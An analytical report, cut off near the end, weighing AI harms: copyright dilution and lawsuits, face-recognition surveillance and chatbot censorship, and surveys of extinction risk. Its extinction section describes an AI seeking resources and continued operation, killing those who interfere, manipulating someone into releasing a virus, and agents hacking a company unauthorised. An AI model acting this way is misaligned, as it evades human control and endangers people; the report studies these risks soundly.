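Suppose readers buy a million romance novels a year, and AI-generated ones take 40% of those sales. Human romance writers lose 40% of their income even if no generated book copies a sentence of theirs. Lawyers call this market dilution. The US Copyright Office accepted it as a possible harm in its May 2025 report on AI training, arguing that "stylistic imitation made possible by its use in training may impact the creator's market". Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* points out that the idea appears neither in the Copyright Act nor in controlling case law. The report's standing is also doubtful. The office released it as a "pre-publication" version, and the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025)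 found that there was still no final version by July 2025.

Judge Vince Chhabria took the dilution argument seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after Alsup's ruling. He found fair use on the evidence before him but warned that dilution could defeat the defence in a better-prepared case. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects in a subtitle that "Competition Is Not Infringement". Copyright has never protected romance writers from other romance writers, including those who learned the trade by reading them. The reply is that no human competitor can write thousands of novels a month.

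Much of the dispute is about whether the copying causes authors' losses. If a developer removed one novelist's books from the training data, the model would write romance about as well as before, so the copying of her books explains almost none of her loss. If the developer removed every romance novel, the model would probably write romance badly. Copying all the novels can therefore do romance novelists as a group a great deal of harm, even though copying any one novelist's books does her almost none. An estimate of dilution has to compare the whole group with and without the copying, because a baseline that changes one author's treatment at a time will miss this harm.

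### Is the right itself getting weaker?

The law in late 2026 is unsettled almost everywhere. The first American appeals court to rule on fair use and AI training, the Third Circuit, sided with the copyright owner in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS had built a legal search tool from memos based on 25,000 of Westlaw's summaries of judgments, and hoped to replace Westlaw with it. The court found this use "minimally transformative, at best", and counted the harm to a growing market in training licences against ROSS. But the tool only retrieved passages from judgments and wrote nothing new. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the judges expressly distinguished it from generative AI.

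The next large ruling should come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing the combined cases of the Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 outside briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US Department of Justice supports OpenAI. In December the appeals court above him revived claims by two other media companies that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

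Britain's main case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, did not settle whether training an AI model on copyrighted work is infringement. Getty, which licenses photographs, dropped its claim over the training of the Stable Diffusion image generator because it could not show that any copying had happened in Britain. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes part of this difficulty to Stability's limited record-keeping. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected the argument that the model is an infringing copy, but the following month the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point (Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*).

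In the EU, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice, gave his opinion on Google's Gemini chatbot in November 2026. He thinks the text-and-data-mining exception generally covers training, but a chatbot's answers may infringe a publisher's right if the chatbot got past a paywall, or if an answer reuses an article's wording so fully that nobody needs to read the original (Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*). The court usually follows such opinions but doesn't have to. Landauro and Foo (2026) expected its judgment within months (*Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*).

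A right can also weaken because owners cannot enforce it. Suppose a licence costs $1,000 and a court would make a developer pay $3,000 for copying without one. A developer who cares only about money buys the licence if the chance of getting caught is above one in three. Below that, copying is cheaper. In *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), the European Publishers Council asks how publishers can enforce their rights when they cannot find out whether a developer used their articles. Getty's trouble proving where the copying took place suggests that this is a practical problem and not just a lobbying point.

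There is no credible estimate of the total harm from weaker copyright protection. Creators would lose some licence income every year the weaker protection lasted, but nobody knows what a licence would cost or how long that protection would stay weak. A legislature could restore it later, which makes this harm easier to reverse than most.

### Is this the mildest of the five?

Much of the loss is a transfer from creators to other people and companies. In PMP Strategy's own figures for music, creators lose €4 billion in 2028, and the companies selling AI music services take in €4 billion that year. The match is partly coincidence, since some customers of these services would never have paid a musician, and the companies spend much of their revenue on chips and electricity. Customers who pay less for music also gain. The Department of Justice went further in its court papers, claiming that the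 public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026)).

Money also repairs this harm better than it repairs most others. A royalty paid three years late with interest is still worth about as much as one paid on time. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, owners had claimed payment for 91% of the books in the *Bartz* settlement by April 2026, and Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files it downloaded.

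The transfer argument fails for works that never get made. A novelist might need $30,000 to make a book worth her time and expect to earn $40,000. If AI competition cuts that to $25,000, she takes another job and is $10,000 worse off than if she had written the book at the old rate. If 10,000 readers would each have valued the book at $5 more than its price, they lose a further $50,000 in total, and nobody gains it. AI-generated novels may make up for some of this, and cheap tools may help other people finish books they otherwise wouldn't have, so the total number of works could easily rise.

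Journalism is the more worrying case, because a chatbot can only summarise an investigation that somebody has carried out. In the unsealed filings, a Microsoft executive described a "doom loop" that would damage both the company's models and the web. If newspapers close, publishers lose revenue and the public loses reporting.

Some creators also object to losing control, whatever the price. An illustrator may not want her drawings used to train an image generator, and a singer may not want a machine to imitate his voice. Payment compensates them for lost income but doesn't restore their power to refuse. Only 350 valid requests to leave the *Bartz* settlement arrived on time, covering 1,802 books, but leaving meant giving up about $3,000 a book and suing alone, so the count is weak evidence of how many authors feel this strongly. Copyright is also a poor way to protect a voice, since it covers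 recordings and not the sound of a person. Holland & Knight's *Copyrightability And Infringement* describes how American states have begun to pass separate laws against the unauthorised use of artists by AI.

The loss also falls on a small group. Case 2's $12.5 billion would be $38 each if spread over 330 million Americans, and hardly anyone would notice, but it costs each of 500,000 creators $25,000. This is a good reason to rank the harm higher than its net cost alone would justify, though the same reason applies at least as strongly to the displaced workers in case 1.

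#### What stronger copyright would cost

Copyright restricts expression, because an owner can ask a court to stop someone publishing words or pictures. This power is much narrower than state censorship, since anyone may still state the same facts in other words. But anyone who counts weaker copyright as a harm should also count what stronger copyright would prevent. If AI developers needed permission to train on any copyrighted work, a large company could buy thousands of licences, but a university laboratory or a library probably could not. An owner could also refuse a licence to a researcher whose conclusions she expected to dislike.

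Groups that defend free expression disagree about where the balance lies. Hendrix lists the online civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association among those backing OpenAI and Microsoft. PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of speech, backs the publishers and authors. A rule that let developers copy works for a set fee would leave copyright owners, including creators, unable to refuse, and small laboratories would still have to find the money.

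### Case 2 against the evidence

The CISAC forecast of €22 billion is roughly $25 billion, twice the total in case 2, and it leaves out writers, illustrators and photographers. Spread evenly over the more than five million creators CISAC represents, the loss comes to under €900 a year each. But creative incomes are very uneven. If the 500,000 who earn most bore half the loss, each would lose €4,400 a year, or about $5,000, which is the figure in case 2. That is 24% of the income of someone earning $21,000 from creative work. Case 2 is therefore a reasonable size if the forecast is right, but too large if creators lose much less than the amount "at risk".

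The five-year limit is harder to defend, since a lasting change in the law would not end after five years. At $2.5 billion a year, the gross loss would take 40 years to reach the $100 billion of case 1. If later losses are discounted at 5% a year, the rate in the displaced-worker estimates, even a permanent loss amounts to about $50 billion in today's terms. On lost income alone, case 2 is therefore milder than case 1, even if creators never recover what they lose each year. The comparison leaves out unwritten books, closed newspapers and creators' loss of the power to refuse use of their work, because none of these has a reliable price.

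## How bad are AI surveillance and censorship?

Governments spied on people and banned books long before AI existed, but the law and the cost of staff helped limit them. Suppose a city has 500,000 cameras and one officer can follow 20 screens. Watching every camera would take 25,000 officers at any moment, or about 110,000 on the payroll to cover nights and weekends. Those officers still couldn't name most of the people they saw. Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, compares it with lists made from stored photographs, and alerts an officer when two lists are close enough, so the city needs staff only to deal with the alerts.

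Reading everything used to be just as impractical. A keyword filter is cheap to run, but it catches only the words on its list, so people get round it with misspellings and hints. A language model can sort messages by meaning, so a censor can look for complaints about the mayor without guessing how people will phrase them. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom around the world, warned in 2023 that AI made surveillance and disinformation faster and cheaper (Taipei Times, 2023).

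*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence that AI surveillance saves labour. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying face recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. One 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people.

### Does face recognition stop protests?

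Beraja and colleagues also tested whether face recognition suppresses unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 and matched them by prefecture, an administrative area usually built around one city, to contracts that public security agencies had signed with face recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

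Police buy the most face recognition software where they expect trouble, so simply comparing prefectures that have it with those that don't would be misleading. A prefecture with a lot of it might have many protests and still have fewer than it would have had without it. Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather, which police can't control and which affects how much people protest, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They estimated how much unrest each quarter's weather would normally produce, then checked whether the same weather produced less in prefectures with more face recognition.

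A one-standard-deviation increase in face recognition software reduced the weather's effect by a quarter, or by about half where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no such difference. Face recognition software bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, didn't either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local government.

The quarter is a reduction in the weather's effect on protests, not in the number of protests. The weather was close to random but the purchases weren't, so something else about the prefectures that bought most could explain part of the result. In the main version of the analysis, the reduction is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than economists usually want, though it passes the usual 5% test when the analysis allows for differences in population. The evidence supports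 the claim that face recognition makes protest somewhat rarer, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. The effect may also spread abroad, because firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a contract from the police in a restive area.

### What people stop doing when someone is watching

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen doing it. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for one after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. He tracked 32 months of views of 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related terms on a government monitoring list.

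Average monthly views fell by about a fifth, from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards. This could have been part of a general decline, so Penney also fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from the existing trend. The model estimated an immediate fall of 995,085 views, a third of the total for May 2013. He initially found no significant change in the trend after that, but later concluded that the long-term trend had also changed.

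The study had no true control group, because the leaks could have affected every reader. Other news also affected traffic to these articles. Wars in the Middle East caused two enormous spikes, one before the leaks and one after. In a separate survey, 415 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62. Some people would avoid these subjects, but most of the traffic continued.

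Lawyers have doubted chilling effects for decades. In 1972 the US Supreme Court refused to accept a "subjective 'chill'" in place of a specific harm, and Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of the theory, thought its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Nobody can count the questions people didn't ask, but page views come close to such a count, which makes Penney's result useful.

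The agency was already collecting the data before June 2013, but people only learned about it then. Secret surveillance may therefore have no chilling effect, although it can still lead to blackmail or arrest. Visible cameras may keep people away from a meeting even when no officer is watching. The face recognition in case 3 is constant and citywide, so residents would presumably know about it.

### Wrongful arrests

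In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a picture of the thief. They held him for about 30 hours. Human rights assessors treat such arrests as a standard example of harm. A handbook from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Kernell and Veiberg (2020), in *Guidance on HRIA of Digital Activities*, describes a police system that makes more false matches for ethnic minorities and so leads to more wrongful arrests among them. (HRIA stands for human rights impact assessment.)

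Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it checks everyone. Suppose the software in case 3 checks each of the 10 million residents against a list of suspects once a day, and wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. That produces 10 false matches a day and about 18,000 over the five years. If officers notice and dismiss 95% of them, they still stop or arrest about 900 innocent people. If the error rate is five times higher for a minority that makes up a tenth of the city, false matches rise to 14 a day, and 5 of them involve members of the minority.

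Nine hundred wrongful stops is a low rate for a city of 10 million, but the police would have had no reason to stop most of these people without the software. The number also depends heavily on how carefully officers check its results, and a department under pressure to make arrests may not check them carefully.

### Automated censorship

The same arithmetic applies to filters that remove posts. Suppose users publish a billion posts a day, of which a million break the rules. Software that catches 95% of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others removes 950,000 posts that break the rules and nearly 10 million that don't. A platform can reduce the wrongful removals by removing only the clearest cases or by having people review the rest, but review takes time. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports that India cut the time platforms have to remove content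 flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. A platform that cannot check a satirical video in three hours will usually take it down.

Chatbots make another kind of censorship possible. A search engine gives readers a list of pages to choose from, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, and whoever controls the chatbot can decide what that answer leaves out. China's 2024 technical standard for generative AI tells developers to test whether their systems refuse at least 95% of a set of questions on forbidden subjects and no more than 5% of a set they are supposed to answer. The second limit means a developer can't comply by making the chatbot refuse every question about China.

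Omissions are harder to measure than refusals. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. A researcher can look for omissions by listing ten well-established facts about an event, putting the same question to a filtered and an unfiltered version of the chatbot, and counting how many of the facts each answer contains. If the unfiltered answer contains eight and the filtered one five, the filter has removed three. Comparing chatbots from two different companies is less reliable, because the companies trained them on different text, and one chatbot's training text may have covered fewer of the facts.

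Vesteinsson's report is the 2026 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, Freedom House's yearly survey of internet freedom. It records a 16th consecutive year of global decline, with conditions worse in 16 of the 38 countries covered and better in eight. Freedom House's *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies* (2025) gives the previous edition's count of worsening countries as 27, but the two counts aren't comparable because the 2026 survey left out 34 countries. The remaining 38 have about 71% of the world's internet users. According to *ইন্টারনেট স্বাধীনতায় বাংলাদেশের উন্নতি, গণমাধ্যম নিয়ে উদ্বেগ* (2026), a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, 30.8% of all users worldwide live in countries rated Not Free and 9.1% in countries rated Free.

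Most of the worst censorship in the survey did not need AI. Iran's government shut down the internet for most of the population for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown the survey has recorded. Russia cut off mobile internet in Moscow for 19 days. Freedom has been declining since long before chatbots. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) lists media freedom, personal expression and due process as the freedoms hit hardest over two decades. The harm from AI is only what it adds to that decline, and nobody has measured that separately. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) lists AI-generated content as one of several methods behind the growing manipulation of online information, along with paid commenters and fake news sites.

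### A test for harms without a price

Lost wages and royalties can be measured in dollars, but the most widely used test of severity for a loss of privacy or free expression comes from the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It considers the harm's scale (gravity), scope and irremediability. According to UNGP Reporting, irremediability depends on whether people can be restored to their "prior enjoyment of the right(s)", so compensating someone doesn't necessarily make an impact remediable.

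The test forms part of a human rights impact assessment. Kernell and Veiberg explain how to assess a digital product. Assessors look for anything the product does, or could do, that limits people's ability to enjoy their rights. They then judge severity from the point of view of the people affected, usually by talking to them. In one of the handbook's examples, a bank that wants to keep its staff scans their emails to find out how satisfied they are. The employees have consented in their contracts, but union membership falls sharply because they fear that the bank can see who is organising. An assessor who checked only whether the employees had consented would miss the most serious effect.

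Europe has two versions of the UN test adapted to AI. The CAI Secretariat, which supports the AI committee of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), drafted a method that starts by examining where and how a government or company will use a system. Assessors use scale, scope and likelihood at this stage to decide how thorough the rest of the assessment should be, so a spam filter gets less attention than software that advises judges. They then consult the people affected, judge how severe the possible harms are, plan how to reduce them and arrange ways for victims to seek a remedy. They repeat the assessment until the system goes out of use. The draft also counts effects on future generations, which the UN test doesn't mention, as part of scope.

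Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, public bodies and some companies will have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how long and how often they will use it, which groups it could affect, what specific harms it could do them, and what they will do if those harms occur. This covers scope fairly well and touches on remedies, but Article 27 gives no way to score how grave an impact is. It also leaves the assessment to the organization using the system. That may work for a hospital that wants to avoid discriminating by accident, but a government that filters chatbots to silence its critics is unlikely to report doing so.

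#### Why severity counts for more than probability

Under human rights practice, a company would address a small risk of torture before a large risk of a privacy leak, even if the leak had the greater expected harm. Suppose the company can fix only one of two problems this month. One has a 50% chance of revealing 10,000 customers' shopping habits, and the other has a 2% chance of leading the police to five activists, whom the police would torture. The expected number of victims is 5,000 for the leak and 0.1 for the torture. Even if torturing a person counts as 10,000 times worse than revealing their shopping habits, the leak still has the greater expected harm, by 5,000 to 1,000.

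There are good reasons for this. The company makes money from the product while the activists bear the risk, and nobody asked them whether 2% was acceptable. Adding up small harms across thousands of customers also ignores that a right is supposed to protect each person, even when overriding it would benefit many others. And torture is irreversible, whereas the company can apologise for the leak and tighten its security later.

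The multiplication would put the activists first if torture were given a factor of 100,000, but someone would have to choose that factor, and the UN test exists largely because people don't agree on it. However, a company that put severity first and ignored probability completely would never get to the leak, because almost any product could conceivably contribute to somebody's death. Giving priority to severity makes sense among harms with a real chance of happening, but it gives little guidance when one of them is enormous and very unlikely.

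### Rating cases 3 and 4

Cases 3 and 4 are both certain, so only their severity matters. Scope is the easiest part to judge. The cameras affect 10 million people and the filter affects 100 million, enough to make both impacts severe on scope alone. The person-years in the two totals are less informative. Suppose each chatbot user asks ten questions a year on forbidden subjects and the filter blocks 95% of them. This makes 950 million blocked answers a year, but only nine or ten per person. In a real population, many people would never ask such questions and a few would ask every day, yet a person-year counts them all equally.

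The scale of the harm depends on facts that the cases leave open. In case 3, every resident loses the ability to go out without being identified. This is a moderate loss for most people, perhaps one they stop noticing, but it could be grave for someone who organises strikes or is hiding from a violent husband who has a friend in the police. Much depends on whether the city deletes its records each night or lets officers search them for critics.

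In case 4, the scale of the harm depends on what else people can read. If newspapers and foreign websites are open, a user whose chatbot won't answer a question about a massacre can find the answer elsewhere in a minute. If the state already blocks those sources, an unfiltered chatbot would have been one of the few ways to find out, so the same filter does more harm.

Irremediability also varies within each case. The city can switch off its cameras and the state can lift its filter. Censorship can recede fairly quickly, as in Bangladesh, whose *Freedom on the Net* score has risen from 40 to 50 out of 100 in the two years since an uprising removed its prime minister. But a prisoner can't get back five years spent in jail. Lifting the filter also can't undo the votes of people who never learned that a minister was corrupt, and many of them will not know what they missed.

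| Version of the case | Scale | Scope | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, records deleted nightly | Moderate | 10 million | Low |
| 3, records used against critics | Grave for critics, moderate for others | 10 million | High for critics |
| 4, other sources open | Slight | 100 million | Low |
| 4, other sources blocked too | Serious | 100 million | Medium |

The test has no rule for weighing ten times the scope against a graver effect on fewer people. Since any one of the three characteristics can make an impact severe, a reasonable reading puts the second version of case 3 first, because people lose their liberty and some never recover what they lost. The harsher version of case 4 comes next. The order of the two milder versions is much less clear, since one is a moderate loss for 10 million people and the other a slight loss for 100 million. Severity varies at least as much within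 each case as between the two, so ranking surveillance above censorship depends mostly on assumptions about how the government behaves.

### When two assessors disagree

Scale has no unit of measurement, so two assessors can apply the test correctly and reach different ratings. One could think of a shopper and rate the cameras moderate, while another thinks of a union organiser and rates them grave. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, object that words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude" are vague or circular. For example, assessors often break gravity down into intensity, consequences and duration, but then judge intensity by how important the affected interest is, which is close to the question they started with.

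Malgieri and Santos want to replace these words with a catalogue of parameters. They treat interference with a right as a matter of degree, ranging from ordinary social contact to outright violation, whereas courts usually ask only whether someone has violated the right. Their parameters are partly objective and partly subjective, and cover effects on individuals, groups and society. For case 3, an assessor could record how many hours a day the cameras follow a typical resident, how long the city keeps the footage, how many officials can search it, and whether someone can challenge a false match. Two assessors could agree on all of these, which would narrow any remaining disagreement to specific questions, such as how much a month of stored footage matters compared with a missing right of appeal.

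The subjective part is harder. Malgieri and Santos draw on methods for studying how people perceive an interference, while Kernell and Veiberg warn that perceptions should not be decisive. People may feel safe on a platform whose promise to anonymize their data is worthless, or believe a platform is hiding their posts when the posts are just unpopular. Malgieri and Santos also describe an approach they attribute to the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, in which experts place each impact within a range. This is more realistic than a precise score, but Malgieri and Santos think experts still lack solid guidance for choosing the range. Some human rights scholars would rather not quantify rights at all.

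Freedom House fixes its questions and weights in advance, which makes its scores easier to compare and to challenge. It asks the same 21 questions about every country and gives up to 25 points for internet access, 35 for freedom from limits on content and 40 for respect for users' rights. Turkey received 1 point out of 6 on state blocking of content and 0 out of 4 on forced removals, according to Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026). The weights can still be disputed. Four of the five points Bangladesh gained in 2026 were for better access, while more than 280 of its journalists faced politically motivated charges. Someone who cares more about these charges than about internet access could reasonably think the country improved less than its score suggests.

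For now, the test is better for identifying severe harms than for ranking them. Assessors could make it more reliable by having two people rate the same cases separately and publishing how often they agree.

### Harm to people nobody was watching

The people under surveillance are not the only ones it harms. Suppose the tap water in a city of 10 million is unsafe, and cameras keep 30,000 people away from a protest about it. Each of them loses the chance to speak out, which she values at $50. That comes to $1.5 million. Suppose also that a larger protest would have had a 5% better chance of getting the water cleaned up, which would be worth $100 to every resident. The full expected loss is then

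$$L = na + pNb$$

where $n$ people each lose $a$ by staying at home, $p$ is the lost chance of success, and each of $N$ residents would have gained $b$. The second term is 0.05 × 10 million × $100, or $50 million, more than thirty times the first. Nearly all of the harm falls on people who never planned to protest and may not care about cameras.

A sceptic could say that these are still harms to individuals, and that a correct total of everyone's losses would include them. That is true of the water example, but the harm is greater than the sum of the losses that people notice and could complain about. An assessor who interviewed the residents would hear from some who disliked the cameras, but not from anyone who knew that the cameras had deprived them of clean water. A society where people argue openly may also be valuable in itself, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

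The Chinese evidence is consistent with this kind of loss. Much of what Beraja and colleagues count as unrest is ordinary politics, such as demands for material aid or policy changes, and threats to boycott. If face recognition makes these rarer, officials hear fewer complaints, including justified ones. The saving in labour also matters, because a state that needs 110,000 people to watch a city has to worry that some of them will refuse an order or talk to a journalist. That risk is much smaller with a few hundred operators.

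Censorship also hides evidence of other harms. Vesteinsson describes how the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí banned the deliberate spread of AI-generated disinformation. In May 2026 the authorities used the law to arrest two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. Whether or not he was right, journalists there now have a reason to avoid covering similar accusations. A low number of reported abuses in a heavily censored country is therefore weak evidence that few took place.

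The Council of Europe draft deals with this by assessing harm to democracy and the rule of law separately from harm to individuals. Under the draft, assessors consider, for instance, whether a system could interfere with fair elections or political participation. This improves on the UN test, which counts affected people and can easily miss effects on everyone else. But an assessor could count the frightened protesters twice, once as individuals and again as damage to democracy. In the formula, they belong only in the first term. For cases 3 and 4, the second term is probably larger whenever the government uses the technology against its critics, and it could keep growing after the five years. If such a government could never be removed, the result would be an existential catastrophe, which is far worse than either case.

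### When monitoring and moderation protect people

Monitoring and removing content are not always repressive. People use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, and even Freedom House, which mostly criticises censorship, thinks governments are right to make platforms remove them. Kernell and Veiberg say that failing to moderate can itself violate rights. In one of their examples, a social media company takes a "hands off" approach before an election in a country at risk of ethnic violence, and so contributes to harm to people's health and safety. Face recognition can also help the police find a kidnapped child or a murderer. Some writers even defend mass surveillance as protection against catastrophe, but that argument is about which harm to prevent first and doesn't make the surveillance any less severe.

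Human rights assessments deliberately leave out most benefits. Kernell and Veiberg allow assessors to note them, but not in a way that distracts from harms. This is sensible when a company wants to offset a wrongful arrest with a popular new feature. But it also means that the test measures something like gross loss, so a city that cuts its murder rate with face recognition gets the same severity rating as one that does the same harm and achieves nothing.

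The same law often both protects and represses people. The Indian rules that shortened the deadline for removals also require labels on AI-generated content, which Vesteinsson welcomes. Australia banned children under 16 from social media, and platforms closed about five million accounts. Platforms may check ages by scanning faces or identity documents, and these records can leak. In one early survey, 85% of under-16s said they were still using social media, and a fifth of those surveyed had handed over a photograph of their face.

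These benefits matter much more for case 3 than for case 4. Face recognition that searches only for people wanted for serious crimes, deletes everyone else's data and allows appeals could plausibly do more good than harm, although constant surveillance of a whole city for five years goes well beyond that. A filter that removed only bomb-making instructions would also be easy to defend. But the filter in case 4 stops people from discussing their government, and it mainly benefits the officials they would have criticised.

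## How bad, and how likely, is human extinction?

Case 5 assumes a 1% chance of human extinction within twenty years, with 8.2 billion deaths. Whether 1% is reasonable depends on what AI systems and the people using them will do, which can't be determined from payroll records or protest counts. The number of deaths is the world's population, but philosophers disagree about whether those deaths are the main part of the loss.

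### How AI could kill everyone

AI safety researchers discuss loss of control more than any other route to extinction. In this scenario, a company gives a capable system a goal, and the system pursues it in ways that nobody intended and nobody can stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why the system wouldn't need to hate anyone. More resources, continued operation and greater freedom to act could help with many different goals, so a system might acquire them without being told to. It might then use up things people need to survive, or kill anyone able to interfere.

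AI could also help people build weapons, especially engineered viruses, by supplying skills that a murderous group lacks. The two routes can combine. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide each route to extinction into steps: something dangerous has to affect the real world, spread widely, get past every attempt to stop it, bring down civilisation and leave no survivors who can recover. Each step needs its own evidence. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI hacked into another company. This is good evidence that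 agents can do serious things nobody authorised, but very weak evidence that anything could kill the last few families on a remote island.

### What people estimate

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It collected predictions from experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear weapons, and from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, so the tournament's AI figures are now mainly of historical interest.

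AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. This was the main question in the fourth survey since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research group, which published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

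The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years, not how likely it is to cause extinction. Panel members answered once for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 (slow progress) and once for a world where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then (rapid progress).

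| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
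| Experts, 2026 panel | May–June 2026 | The same by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The panel's answers, combined with those from the 2022 tournament, give a rough idea of the chance of extinction. The median expert in the tournament thought extinction from any cause by 2100 was 30% as likely as catastrophe (6% against 20%). Among superforecasters it was 11% as likely (1% against 9%). If those proportions hold for AI, the panel's figures for 2050 imply a chance of extinction of 0.1 to 0.3% with slow progress and 0.6 to 1.5% with rapid progress. This method is crude because it combines different people's answers to different questions, but it suggests that the 1% in case 5 is reasonable if AI advances quickly.

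Individual estimates vary far more than these medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes an estimate of about 50%, with no timeframe, by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

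### Why the estimates are so far apart

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The three 10% estimates above, for example, are for different events. AI Impacts asked its respondents about extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline. Hubinger was talking about extinction alone, within a decade. The 2026 panel estimated the chance that over a tenth of humanity would die by 2100 if progress is rapid. A constant 10% chance of extinction per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100, so Hubinger is much more pessimistic than the panel.

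Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, which used almost the same question as AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

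AI Impacts has tried to rule out this kind of bias. The survey's leader explains in its *FAQ* that the invitations didn't mention risk, and that in 2023 people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the result by replying in greater numbers. It doesn't answer the critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, who think that asking about extinction promotes the idea. Someone who has never considered the matter may be especially open to suggestion. Portfolio reports that when another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. The rest could still have thought it had a 10% chance, since people often worry most about things that are more likely and closer.

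Even people who agree on the question and the facts can reach very different estimates, because small disagreements multiply. Suppose that extinction requires five things to go wrong in turn. Someone who gives each a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.001%. Their estimates differ by a factor of six at each step and nearly 8,000 overall. The second person may also be wrong to keep the chance at 10% throughout. If an AI system were capable enough to get past the first few safeguards, the later ones would be less likely to hold, so the chances should rise with each step.

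### What such a number can mean

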